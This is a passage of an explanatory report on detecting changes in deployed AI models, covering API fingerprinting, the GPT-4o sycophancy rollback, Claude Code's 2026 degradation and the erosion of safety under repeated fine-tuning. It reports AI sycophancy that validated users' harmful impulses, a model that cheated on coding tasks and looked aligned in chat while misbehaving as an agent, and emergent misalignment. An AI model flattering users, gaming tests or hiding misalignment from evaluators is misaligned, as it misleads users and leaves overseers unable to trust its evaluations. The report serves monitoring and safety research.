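A fixed window would also show a sudden change as a jump to a new level and a gradual one as a slope, which someone could try to extrapolate. Chauvin and colleagues already have months of hourly readings, so they could look for slopes without sending another request.

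Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a monitor that sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with a stored baseline. It adds up the evidence from successive comparisons, much as the betting test does. In trials with hourly checks, it detected most changes, such as a new model version, at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature, a setting for randomness, from 0.7 to 0.6. Because the baseline stayed the same, each check could add a little more evidence of this small change. All the trials used sudden changes, so they don't show how long a gradual one would take to detect.

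After each alarm, this monitor makes the latest answers its new baseline. This prevents repeated alarms about the same change, but several changes can add up, as they do when a company compares each update only with the previous one. Keeping the original baseline as well would show the total change.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) also used a fixed reference in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, but without log probabilities. They searched for prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost tied, so the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other even at the lowest temperature. A tiny change in the model can break the tie. On TinyChange models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year.

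In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The trial was too short to reveal drift over months. Even in a longer trial, the method would be a poor health indicator, because once a small change has broken the tie between tokens, the model outputs the same token every time and the method can't detect further drift in that direction.

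A fixed reference has a drawback too, because harmless drift accumulates against it and makes harmful changes harder to detect. *Q-TRACE* (2026) describes a system that monitors quantum cryptography equipment for signs of an attack and, for this reason, uses both a fixed and a moving reference. The fixed reference eventually catches attacks that build up slowly enough to evade the moving one. An AI monitor could do the same, comparing neighbouring windows to detect sudden changes and comparing each window with the first to detect slow ones.

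### A large change can be harmless

A sensitive monitor detects small changes but doesn't measure whether they are harmful. For example, one of the 37 alarms came from a model hosted by the provider Chutes. The names of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

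This can trigger the alarm because of how S is calculated. Suppose an endpoint lists four tokens with log probabilities of −1, −2, −3 and −4, and then all four get new names but keep their log probabilities. The old tokens are missing from the new readings, so each gets the lowest value there, −4. The new tokens likewise get −4 in the old readings. The differences are 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the old tokens and the same for the new ones, so S is 12/8, or 1.5, which is well above the limit even though the model hasn't changed.

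Hardware can have a similar effect. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. A month earlier, nearly every check of one model at the provider DeepInfra had triggered an alarm, while checks of the same model at Moonshot, its developer, had triggered none. DeepInfra's users could conclude from this only that their version's answers kept changing, not that it was more dangerous.

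A harmful change can also produce a small signal. An update might make a model more willing to help with one kind of crime but barely affect the token it gives after "x". Raising the limit on S to avoid alarms about harmless changes would make such an update easier to miss. S has no natural failure threshold, because no known value corresponds to an unacceptable rate of harmful answers.

S also does not show which behaviour changed. Chen and colleagues' comparison was more expensive, but it showed that GPT-4 had become less willing to answer sensitive questions. Chauvin and colleagues therefore recommend their method as a cheap first check that prompts a closer investigation. At the rate of change in the field study, a company that relied on ten endpoints would have to repeat its safety evaluation eight or nine times a year, and would still need scheduled evaluations to catch gradual drift.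 In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin accepts small changes as long as providers disclose them, so that users can check whether their applications still work.

A monitor designed to ignore harmless changes may also miss harmful ones. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests whether a provider secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. Honest providers differ in their settings and system prompts, so the researchers set the alarm limits high enough to tolerate a range of these differences. At those limits, MET and another earlier test never detected a provider that swapped the model in 10% of 200 requests.

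Their own method, which did better, runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how unlikely that model would be to write each answer. Different settings tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the method first corrects for a common shift and then counts the answers whose scores are still unusual. It detected the 10% swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints with no substitution. It never detected the swap in one of the other three cases, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model. It also can't show whether the substitute's answers are more harmful than the original's.

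## Two product changes that users noticed before the tests did

An outside monitor can show that a provider has changed something, but the provider usually knows that already. OpenAI changed its chatbot in April 2025, and Anthropic changed its programming agent in March and April 2026. Both companies tested their changes and saw no reason to hold them back, then reversed them after users complained. The chatbot had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with whatever they said, and the agent had become worse at programming.

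### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

The April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, changed its weights as well as its system prompt, according to the newsletter Interconnects. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that when the company trains such updates, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

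An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a user shows the chatbot a bad business plan. The main signal gives honest criticism 0.8 and flattery 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If w is the weight on the ratings,

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × user rating

With w at 0.3, criticism scores 0.68 and flattery 0.62, so training favours criticism. With w at 0.4, flattery scores 0.66 and criticism 0.64, so training favours flattery. A modest change in the mixture can therefore reverse what the model learns.

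Before releasing the new version, OpenAI used fixed sets of questions to test its mathematics, programming, chat quality and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged it and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

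OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that employees called this version HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

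OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone on Friday, April 25. Users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It edited the system prompt late that night as a quick fix, and on Monday, April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

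The update changed behaviour that matters for safety. OpenAI wrote that it had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and acknowledged risks to mental health. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. Those cases can't be attributed to a version that was live for less than a week, but they show that an agreeable chatbot can harm a vulnerable person.

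### An approval rating that rose with the fault

OpenAI's metric tracked users' reactions closely, but it moved in the wrong direction. If people like flattery, their approval rises as the chatbot becomes more sycophantic. A CUSUM set to detect a fall in approval would have stayed near zero. Running the A/B test on ten times as many people would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because a larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct a flaw in what the ratings measure.

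OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the update and to judge it. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers have got worse.

Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, which may explain part of the problem. Someone who has just shared a business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, while a stranger comparing two answers has less reason to prefer the flattering one.

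OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. A thumbs-up records how an answer felt at the time, so it can't reflect what happens afterwards, such as a user's café failing a year later.

The complaints after the release are consistent with the A/B test, since most users may have liked the new version while a vocal minority hated it. The minority was right about the fault, but a company can't simply trust complaints instead of approval. When OpenAI later replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5, some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend.

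### How early a sycophancy test could have raised the alarm

OpenAI could have built a usable indicator. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A simple version would give the chatbot a fixed set of bad plans, false beliefs and mediocre poems, and a judge model would count the answers that praised or agreed without good reason.

OpenAI's accounts don't include rates of sycophancy before or after the update. If the rate on such a test had doubled from 10% to 20%, the best possible monitor would have needed about 260 probes to detect the rise, with one false alarm per 100,000 probes. For a rise from 10% to 15%, it would have needed about 940. Either number of probes is small enough to run before a release, so the alarm could have come before April 24, and even before the A/B test. A sequential test comparing the two versions'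 scores could also have detected the rise, and would not have required the rates in advance.

The choice of reference version would also have mattered, because the version OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was itself sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. There had also been a warning in March, when Altman and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

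Suppose the rate of sycophantic answers was 5% before GG, 10% with GG and 20% with HH. A test run at each update would have raised an alarm about GG after about 560 probes, roughly a month before HH. But a test that used GG's 10% rate as its baseline would have shown a full recovery after the rollback, even though the chatbot was still giving sycophantic answers twice as often as at the start of the year.

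OpenAI could also have measured sycophancy in its A/B test. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study that used an automatic classifier on conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. If an update raised the overall rate from 9% to 12%, a company would need about 1,600 such conversations from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a small A/B test could have supplied them quickly. If its rates varied by topic as much as Claude's, OpenAI would also have needed to measure each sensitive topic separately, because an update could increase sycophancy mainly in conversations about spirituality and barely change the overall rate.

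The experts who felt that something was wrong had no measurement to weigh against the A/B results. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, by a former leader of OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing, argues that the company should definitely have had sycophancy tests, but also asks what they would have shown. That depends on the test questions, since a set about business plans might not reveal that the chatbot also encourages a user who is losing touch with reality.

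### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is an agent that reads, writes and runs code on a programmer's computer. In March 2026 users began complaining that it had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. On April 23 Anthropic published a post-mortem that traced the complaints to three changes.

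| Change | Dates in 2026 | Who it affected | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default | "Slightly lower intelligence", no figure |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Users of the same models who returned to a session after more than an hour | No figure |
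| Prompt telling the agent to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Users of those models and of Opus 4.7 | 3% drop on one test for both Opus models |

Anthropic cut the default reasoning effort because the agent sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. It knew from its tests that results would be slightly worse but judged the shorter wait worth it. It told users about the change in a dialog box and made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default.

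The bug came from an attempt to save money and time. Claude Code normally keeps the agent's earlier reasoning so that the agent has a record of why it made each edit. When a user returned after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once. Instead, it deleted all but the latest piece on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach.

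Anthropic described these stale sessions as a corner case, but a fault in a corner case can affect some users for most of the working day. Willison, commenting on the company's post-mortem, estimated that he spent more time in stale sessions than in fresh ones and counted 11 open at that moment.

The prompt limited the agent to 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no drop in performance. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests.

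This was a loss of quality, not safety. Anthropic's account contains no sign that the agent became more willing to help with attacks or act without permission. Worse code can contain more security holes, and Nolan quotes the head of a security firm whose team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. But the same article cites Veracode tests in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, only slightly more than the 51% for the older Opus 4.1.

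### How three steps came to look like a slow decline

This example uses invented but plausible numbers to show how the three changes could combine. Suppose medium effort lowered quality by 4 points for the four-fifths of users who kept it, the bug lowered it by 10 points in 30% of sessions, and the prompt lowered it by 3 points for everyone.

| Period in 2026 | Average loss of quality |
|---|---|
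| March 4 to 25 | 3.2 points |
| March 26 to April 6 | 6.2 points |
| April 7 to 9 | 3.0 points |
| April 10 to 15 | None |
| April 16 to 19 | 3.0 points |

The first two losses were unrelated, so the second gave no reason to expect a third. Until early April, though, they look like steady deterioration. A straight line from March 3 to April 1 would predict a loss of about 9 points by April 15, when the actual loss was zero. People also install updates at different times, which would smooth out each step in the average and make it look even more like a steady decline.

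Individual users had conflicting experiences. Someone who always started fresh sessions would have noticed a decline on March 4 and a recovery on April 7. A colleague who had manually set the effort to high but left sessions open overnight would have noticed no problem until March 26. If they had discussed it in mid-March, each might have doubted the other's account.

Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, partly because some users always make such complaints. According to *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that people constantly complain that Claude has become dumber, although the models mostly do not change.

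Growth in the number of users makes complaints even harder to interpret. Nolan reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025. Dividing complaints by the number of users corrects for growth, but not for new users with different tasks or for a popular post that prompts hundreds of people to complain at once. People also complain only about work they look at. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a user who pointed out that a drop in quality in automated work can go unnoticed until several tasks later.

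### An audit of 6,852 session files

Claude Code stores a record of each session on the user's computer. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that in early April, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, used such records to file a complaint that Claude had "regressed". The analysis, published in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (Vanik, 2026), covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (single actions such as reading or editing a file) from January 30 to April 1.

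The main measure was how many files the agent read per edit. A careful programmer reads the surrounding code before changing it, so a drop in this number suggests carelessness.

| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files it had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
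| March 8 to 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

These mechanical counts show that the agent's behaviour in these projects changed, but they are weak evidence about the cause. The dates do not fit InfoQ's finding that the reported symptoms align closely with the three causes in the post-mortem. Reads per edit had already fallen from 5.2 to 2.8 by the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. According to *The Claude Code Nerf*, Laurenzo's team had been running at maximum effort for some time, so the new default should not have affected it much. The bug began only six days before the data end, and the prompt change came two weeks after they end.

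A different change fits the timing better. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that since February 9 the model had been setting the length of its own reasoning on each turn. He later examined five sessions from another user, all at high effort. He reported that the turns where the agent had made things up contained no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. The post-mortem does not list this change as a cause. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) considers several explanations, including that further investigation did not support Anthropic's first hypothesis, and concludes that the audit's measurements held up better than the explanations based on them.

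The team's work also changed. The audit's figures imply about 83 edits a day before February 13 and about 620 a day from then until March 7. By early March the team was running five to ten or more sessions at once, up from one to three. The ratio could fall without any change in Claude if the tasks were different or if agents divided the reading among themselves.

Another of the audit's figures is weaker evidence than it looks. A script that checked for phrases such as "should I continue?" fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But the team wrote the script phrase by phrase in response to incidents, so it could not have counted much during the good weeks. Claude wrote the report and ended it with a plea to restore its ability to think, which is a reason to recheck the interpretation but doesn't invalidate the counts.

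Even so, the share of edits to unread files would make a promising health indicator, because it can rise before anyone knows whether the code works. The best possible change-point method would need about 70 edits to detect a rise from 6.2% to 24.2%, or roughly one day of this team's work in early February. Edits within a session resemble one another, so detection would realistically take longer, perhaps several days. The alarm would still have come in February, well over a month before the complaint. The team could then have repeated a few old tasks on an unchanged copy of the code to find out whether the model or the work had changed.

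### Alarms that could have caught the three changes

MarginLab was already running an outside tracker that gave Claude Code 50 programming tasks every day and recorded how many it completed. *The Claude Code Nerf* notes that the tracker's status was still "Nominal" around the time of Laurenzo's complaint.

The tracker ran too few tasks to detect small losses. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, one day's result had to move by about 13.8 percentage points to count as significant, a week's by 4.8 and four weeks' by 2.3. The prompt against verbosity was live for four days, or 200 tasks, over which a change would have to reach about 7 points to be significant. Even a CUSUM tuned to a loss of 3 points, with one false alarm a year, would take about 29 days to detect a loss of that size, and about eight days to detect a loss of 7 points.

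The release of a better model on the same day made the prompt's effect even harder to spot. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* puts Claude Code's typical pass rate at about 54% with Opus 4.6 and 65% with Opus 4.7. Brown sells access to competing models, but if the figures are roughly right, a gain of 11 points hid a loss of 3, and comparing the new product with the old one would have shown only an improvement.

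Anthropic needed to run the new model with and without the prompt. If the 3% drop means three percentage points, from 65% to 62%, about 4,000 task attempts in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Running that many is expensive for an outside tracker but feasible for a provider, and the alarm would have come before April 16. The comparison works only with the kinds of tasks that the prompt harms, which Anthropic's original tests evidently lacked.

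A benchmark that runs each task straight through never leaves a session idle for an hour, so it never triggers the deletion bug, however many programming tasks it includes. Staff also missed the bug, partly because an unrelated change in how the software displayed reasoning suppressed it in most sessions. Log-probability tracking would not have detected it either, because neither the model nor the endpoint had changed.

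The bug left a clear trace in the cache, the temporary store that saves the servers from processing a long conversation again on every turn. Returning after an hour should cause one cache miss. With the bug, every later turn caused another, so a session with 20 more turns would have about 20 misses instead of one. Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their usage limits early. The bug was released on March 26 and stayed in place for 15 days. A count of misses per resumed session could have raised an alarm within hours, before anyone measured the output.

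Anthropic had measured the loss in performance from cutting reasoning effort and accepted it, and users disagreed about how much loss was acceptable. Anthropic had not agreed in advance on a failure threshold, such as a maximum loss on difficult tasks, regardless of any gain in speed. Its tests had found a small loss on most tasks, but this was weak evidence about the long, difficult tasks that mattered most to the angriest users.

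### What the companies changed afterwards

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It also promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version, and that it would hold changes that might make the agent less capable for a waiting period, then release them gradually.

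A gradual release also creates a comparison group. If a tenth of users have the change and the rest do not, growth in the user base and the usual level of complaints affect both groups, so a difference between them is probably due to the change. The company has to compare the groups directly, however, because a gradual release makes a sudden change in behaviour look gradual in the overall average.

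Anthropic also tested whether its automated code reviewer would have caught the bug. Opus 4.7 found it when given enough of the surrounding code, and Opus 4.6 did not, so the company is giving the reviewer access to more code. Such a review could stop a fault before release without anyone having to measure the model's behaviour.

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It said it would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a release, even based on testers' impressions and even when A/B results look good. It also planned an early test phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. OpenAI had given little explanation of the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle.

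OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Regular return visits are not a reliable measure of that satisfaction, since HH had done well on them too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

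## Safety lost through repeated fine-tuning

OpenAI and Anthropic could undo their changes by going back to an earlier version. A company that keeps fine-tuning one model may not want to do this, because it would lose what the model has learned since. For example, it might train a model on medical questions, then on legal documents, then on code. Each round starts from the weights the previous round left, so damage can build up.

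### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, using far less data than in earlier stages. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that further training could weaken these refusals even when the new data contained nothing harmful. Researchers now treat this as established, and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites later work showing that some harmless examples weaken refusals more than others.

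One explanation is forgetting. Fine-tuning changes the weights to make the new answers more likely, and training on maths problems, for example, doesn't reward the model for refusing harmful requests. Refusals may also be easy to lose because, according to research cited in *SafeAnchor*, by Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. The model learns to open with a refusal, and fine-tuning on examples that start answering immediately may make that opening less likely.

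Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for the fine-tuning examples that most damage a model's safety. They used Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, and measured each example's gradient, which shows how strongly training on that example would change the model's weights. Fine-tuning on the fifth of examples with the largest gradients damaged safety more than fine-tuning on a random fifth.

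Many of these examples asked the model to classify something, and their content was not notably dangerous. The answers in these examples averaged 11.5 tokens, against 54.6 for examples with middling gradients. A chat model tends to write at length, so training it to give a one-word answer requires a large correction. Training on these examples also left the model closer to its state before safety training than training on the middling ones did.

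### One round of training

Researchers often measure the loss of safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Bach and colleagues measured this rate before and after one round of fine-tuning on 3,000 Dolly examples. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports a similar test with Alpaca, another set of ordinary instructions, on a version of Llama 3.1 that the researchers had safety-trained themselves.

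| Model | Harmless training data | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,000 random Dolly examples | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,000 Dolly examples with the largest gradients | 2.1% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,000 random Dolly examples | 3.2% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,000 Dolly examples with the largest gradients | 3.2% | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1, researchers' own safety training | 100 Alpaca examples | 0% | 67.0% |
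| Llama 3.1, researchers' own safety training | 5,000 Alpaca examples | 0% | 67.9% |

The two studies used different harmful requests, so their rates are not directly comparable. The gap may also reflect the quality of the original safety training. Bach and colleagues started from models that Alibaba and Meta had prepared for public release, which had probably received much more safety training than the models in the other study.

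The number of examples a model has been fine-tuned on is a poor guide to how much safety it has lost, so a company that tracked only that number would learn little about the model's condition. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned separate copies on different tasks. The attack success rate was 66.0% after 5,000 maths problems, 46.4% after 10,000 programming examples, and 6.2% after 5,000 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative.

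### Five rounds in succession

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in turn. After each round they calculated a safety score, the average of the model's refusal rate on harmful requests, its truthfulness and its freedom from social bias. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with SafeAnchor, their method for protecting safety during training.

| After training on | Ordinary fine-tuning | Loss in this round | SafeAnchor |
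|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 91.4 | | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 13.1 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 16.8 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 17.9 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 10.9 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 7.8 | 81.6 |

The score falls in every round, much like measurements of a part that is wearing out. Five repetitions with different random seeds gave similar results, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The order of the first three subjects also made little difference. Across all six orders, the score after three rounds of ordinary fine-tuning was between 40.5 and 44.9. A second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, fell from 88.7 to 39.2 over the same three rounds.

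Bach and colleagues found a less regular pattern when they trained three models on general instructions, maths, medicine and reading comprehension in turn. Over the four stages, the attack success rate averaged 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 44.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 16.6% for the smaller Qwen3-4B. Llama's rate had a standard deviation of 22.5 percentage points between stages, but these figures don't show whether it rose steadily, jumped or partly recovered.

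The order of subjects also seemed to matter much more in this study. When the researchers trained Llama on randomly chosen examples, the average rate was 31.9% in the original order and 7.8% when medicine came before maths. Averaging over stages gives extra weight to an early bad round, which explains part of the difference. But if maths did all the damage, moving it from second to third place would lower the average by only a third, and the average fell by about three-quarters.

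### Estimating how many rounds are left

Suppose a company using ordinary fine-tuning decides that Guo and colleagues' model has failed once its score drops below 50. After two rounds it has lost 29.9 points, or about 15 per round, and is 11.5 points above the threshold. Extending the trend gives

remaining life = 11.5 / 15 ≈ 0.8 rounds

so the model should fail in the third round, and it does. A forecast made after the first round alone would have put the failure in the fourth, one round too late.

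The decline slowed in later rounds. The score after the fifth was 24.9, whereas extrapolating from the first three gives about 12. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a floor on the score, because even a model whose safety has badly eroded still refuses some harmful requests.

But a company would probably not tolerate a fall to 50. If it allowed a loss of only 5% from the original score, the threshold would be 86.8. The first round of ordinary fine-tuning would take the model well below that, so there would be no earlier readings from which to estimate a trend.

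With SafeAnchor, the score falls by about 2 points per round and is still 87.1 after two rounds. This slower loss leaves time to measure it. The forecast is again for failure in the third round, and the score then drops to 85.2.

These forecasts assume that the next round will do about as much damage as the previous ones. That was roughly true of Guo and colleagues' first three subjects, which each used 5,000 examples and the same training settings. It would not hold if a company fine-tuned a model on film reviews for two rounds and then on maths. Five runs of one model also don't show how a different model would decline.

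### When the damage comes all at once

In the Alpaca experiment, the first 100 examples raised the attack success rate by 67 percentage points, and the next 4,900 raised it by less than one. A company that tested its model only after the full round would have found the damage 4,900 examples after most of it had occurred.

Bach and colleagues describe a theory that could explain such collapses. In earlier experiments, researchers added random changes to the weights of several models and measured how often the models still refused. Small changes made almost no difference, but refusals collapsed once the changes passed a certain size. The researchers called the safe region a "safety basin". A model near the basin's edge might refuse as reliably as one in the middle, so its refusal rate would give little warning of a collapse.

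The width of the basin might give more warning. The VISAGE score measures it by changing the weights in many random directions and averaging how far the attack success rate stays below 100%. After one round of fine-tuning on random Dolly examples, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 78.5 to 57.0. The score could show how much further damage a model can take. But each measurement requires access to the weights and many safety tests, and a before-and-after comparison doesn't show whether the score falls steadily over several rounds.

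Researchers have also seen sudden changes in emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In the best-known example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code answered unrelated questions by saying that AI should enslave humanity. The training data in these experiments are harmful, though the harm is often easy to miss.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports when emergent misalignment appeared in seven training runs. On average, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by then. The last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36 of a 40-step run. For Qwen3-235B, it came at step 24 with one random seed and at step 12 with another.

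For a sudden change like this, a company could still use the older method of replacing parts on a timetable. Stopping at step 8 would have avoided misalignment in all seven runs, but some models might not have learned the task by then. The company could also estimate a hazard rate from earlier runs, though neither method shows whether the current run is about to go wrong.

### One change that looks like both a ramp and a step

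The shape of the decline can depend on how researchers measure it. In Kaplan's experiment with harmful medical advice, it depended on whether the model reasoned before answering. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers each, varying the share that were harmful. For each copy, the table gives the percentage-point change in how often it gave acceptable answers to questions about self-interest, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

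| Share of harmful advice | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning off, the damage grows steadily as the share of harmful advice rises. A line through the results at 25% and 50% predicts a drop of about 25 points at 75%, close to the actual 30. With reasoning on, there is almost no damage until the share reaches 90%. A line through the results from 0% to 75% would not reach a 5-point drop until the share exceeded 300%, which is impossible, so it would predict that the model never fails.

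The weights are the same in both columns, so a company that wants to forecast failure should also measure the model with reasoning off, even if its customers always use it with reasoning on. But Kaplan's copies are separate models given different doses, not one model after successive rounds of fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that damage would build up along the same curve over time.

The training method also affects how gradual the drift is. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found that internal changes built up over roughly 60 steps when they trained only a small set of added weights, but levelled off within 10 steps when they trained all the weights. Readings taken every 10 steps would therefore show the same kind of damage as a gradual change in the first case and a sudden jump in the second.

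### Repairing the loss or slowing it

A developer can restore lost safety by retraining the model to refuse harmful requests again. After each round of fine-tuning, SafeAnchor tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below its original value, SafeAnchor retrains the model for 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and the current subject. The refusal rate fell that far three times in 15 rounds, and the 200 steps recovered 2.7 points. Doubling the number of steps recovered only another 0.2 points.

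After a repair, as after any update, the forecast has to be made again, and the repaired model may lose its safety again. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples initially seemed to remove emergent misalignment almost immediately. The researchers then removed a superficial difference between the good and bad training data and found that they could repeatedly switch the models between good and bad behaviour.

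Safety training meant to repair a model can also improve its test results more than its behaviour. Kaplan describes an experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became more broadly misaligned. After safety training with chat prompts, it looked aligned in chat but still misbehaved as an agent. Anyone forecasting failures from the chat tests would have concluded that the training had removed almost all of the misalignment.

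Preventing the loss may be safer than repairing it. Alssum and colleagues tested Dark Experience Replay, which mixes a small number of old safety examples into the new training and keeps the model's responses to them close to the original ones. It cut the attack success rate after maths training from 66.0% to 0.5%, while maths accuracy fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. The method also made the model less helpful. In a harder test, where harmful examples made up 10% of the maths data, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary training.

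Leaving out the most damaging examples also helps. Bach and colleagues trained only on examples with moderate gradients, which reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average attack success rate over four rounds from 36.7% to 10.2%, but training took about 50% longer. Limiting the size of every update instead reduced the rate only to 31.2%.

Another common method, KL regularisation, penalises a model for moving away from its original answers. *Objective Matters* (2026) found that it almost entirely prevented changes in a set of undesirable personality traits when Llama 3.1 8B was learning maths. In Bach and colleagues' experiments, however, it barely protected refusals. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average attack success rate was 33.5% with it and 36.7% without it. A company that tracked only personality traits could therefore miss that its model was refusing fewer harmful requests.

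Some protections work up to a point and then fail. One method that Alssum and colleagues tested keeps the model's internal activity close to the original's. Its attack success rate rose from 2.7% with 10% harmful data mixed into the maths problems to 55.6% with 20%. Similarly, *BLOCK-EM* (2026) prevented emergent misalignment during one pass through the training data by restricting certain internal features, but the misalignment eventually returned when training continued. Protection can therefore replace a gradual, visible loss of safety with a later, sudden one, which is harder to forecast.

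### Persona vectors as health indicators

Damage might be detectable in a model's internal activity before it appears in the model's answers. While a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or malice.

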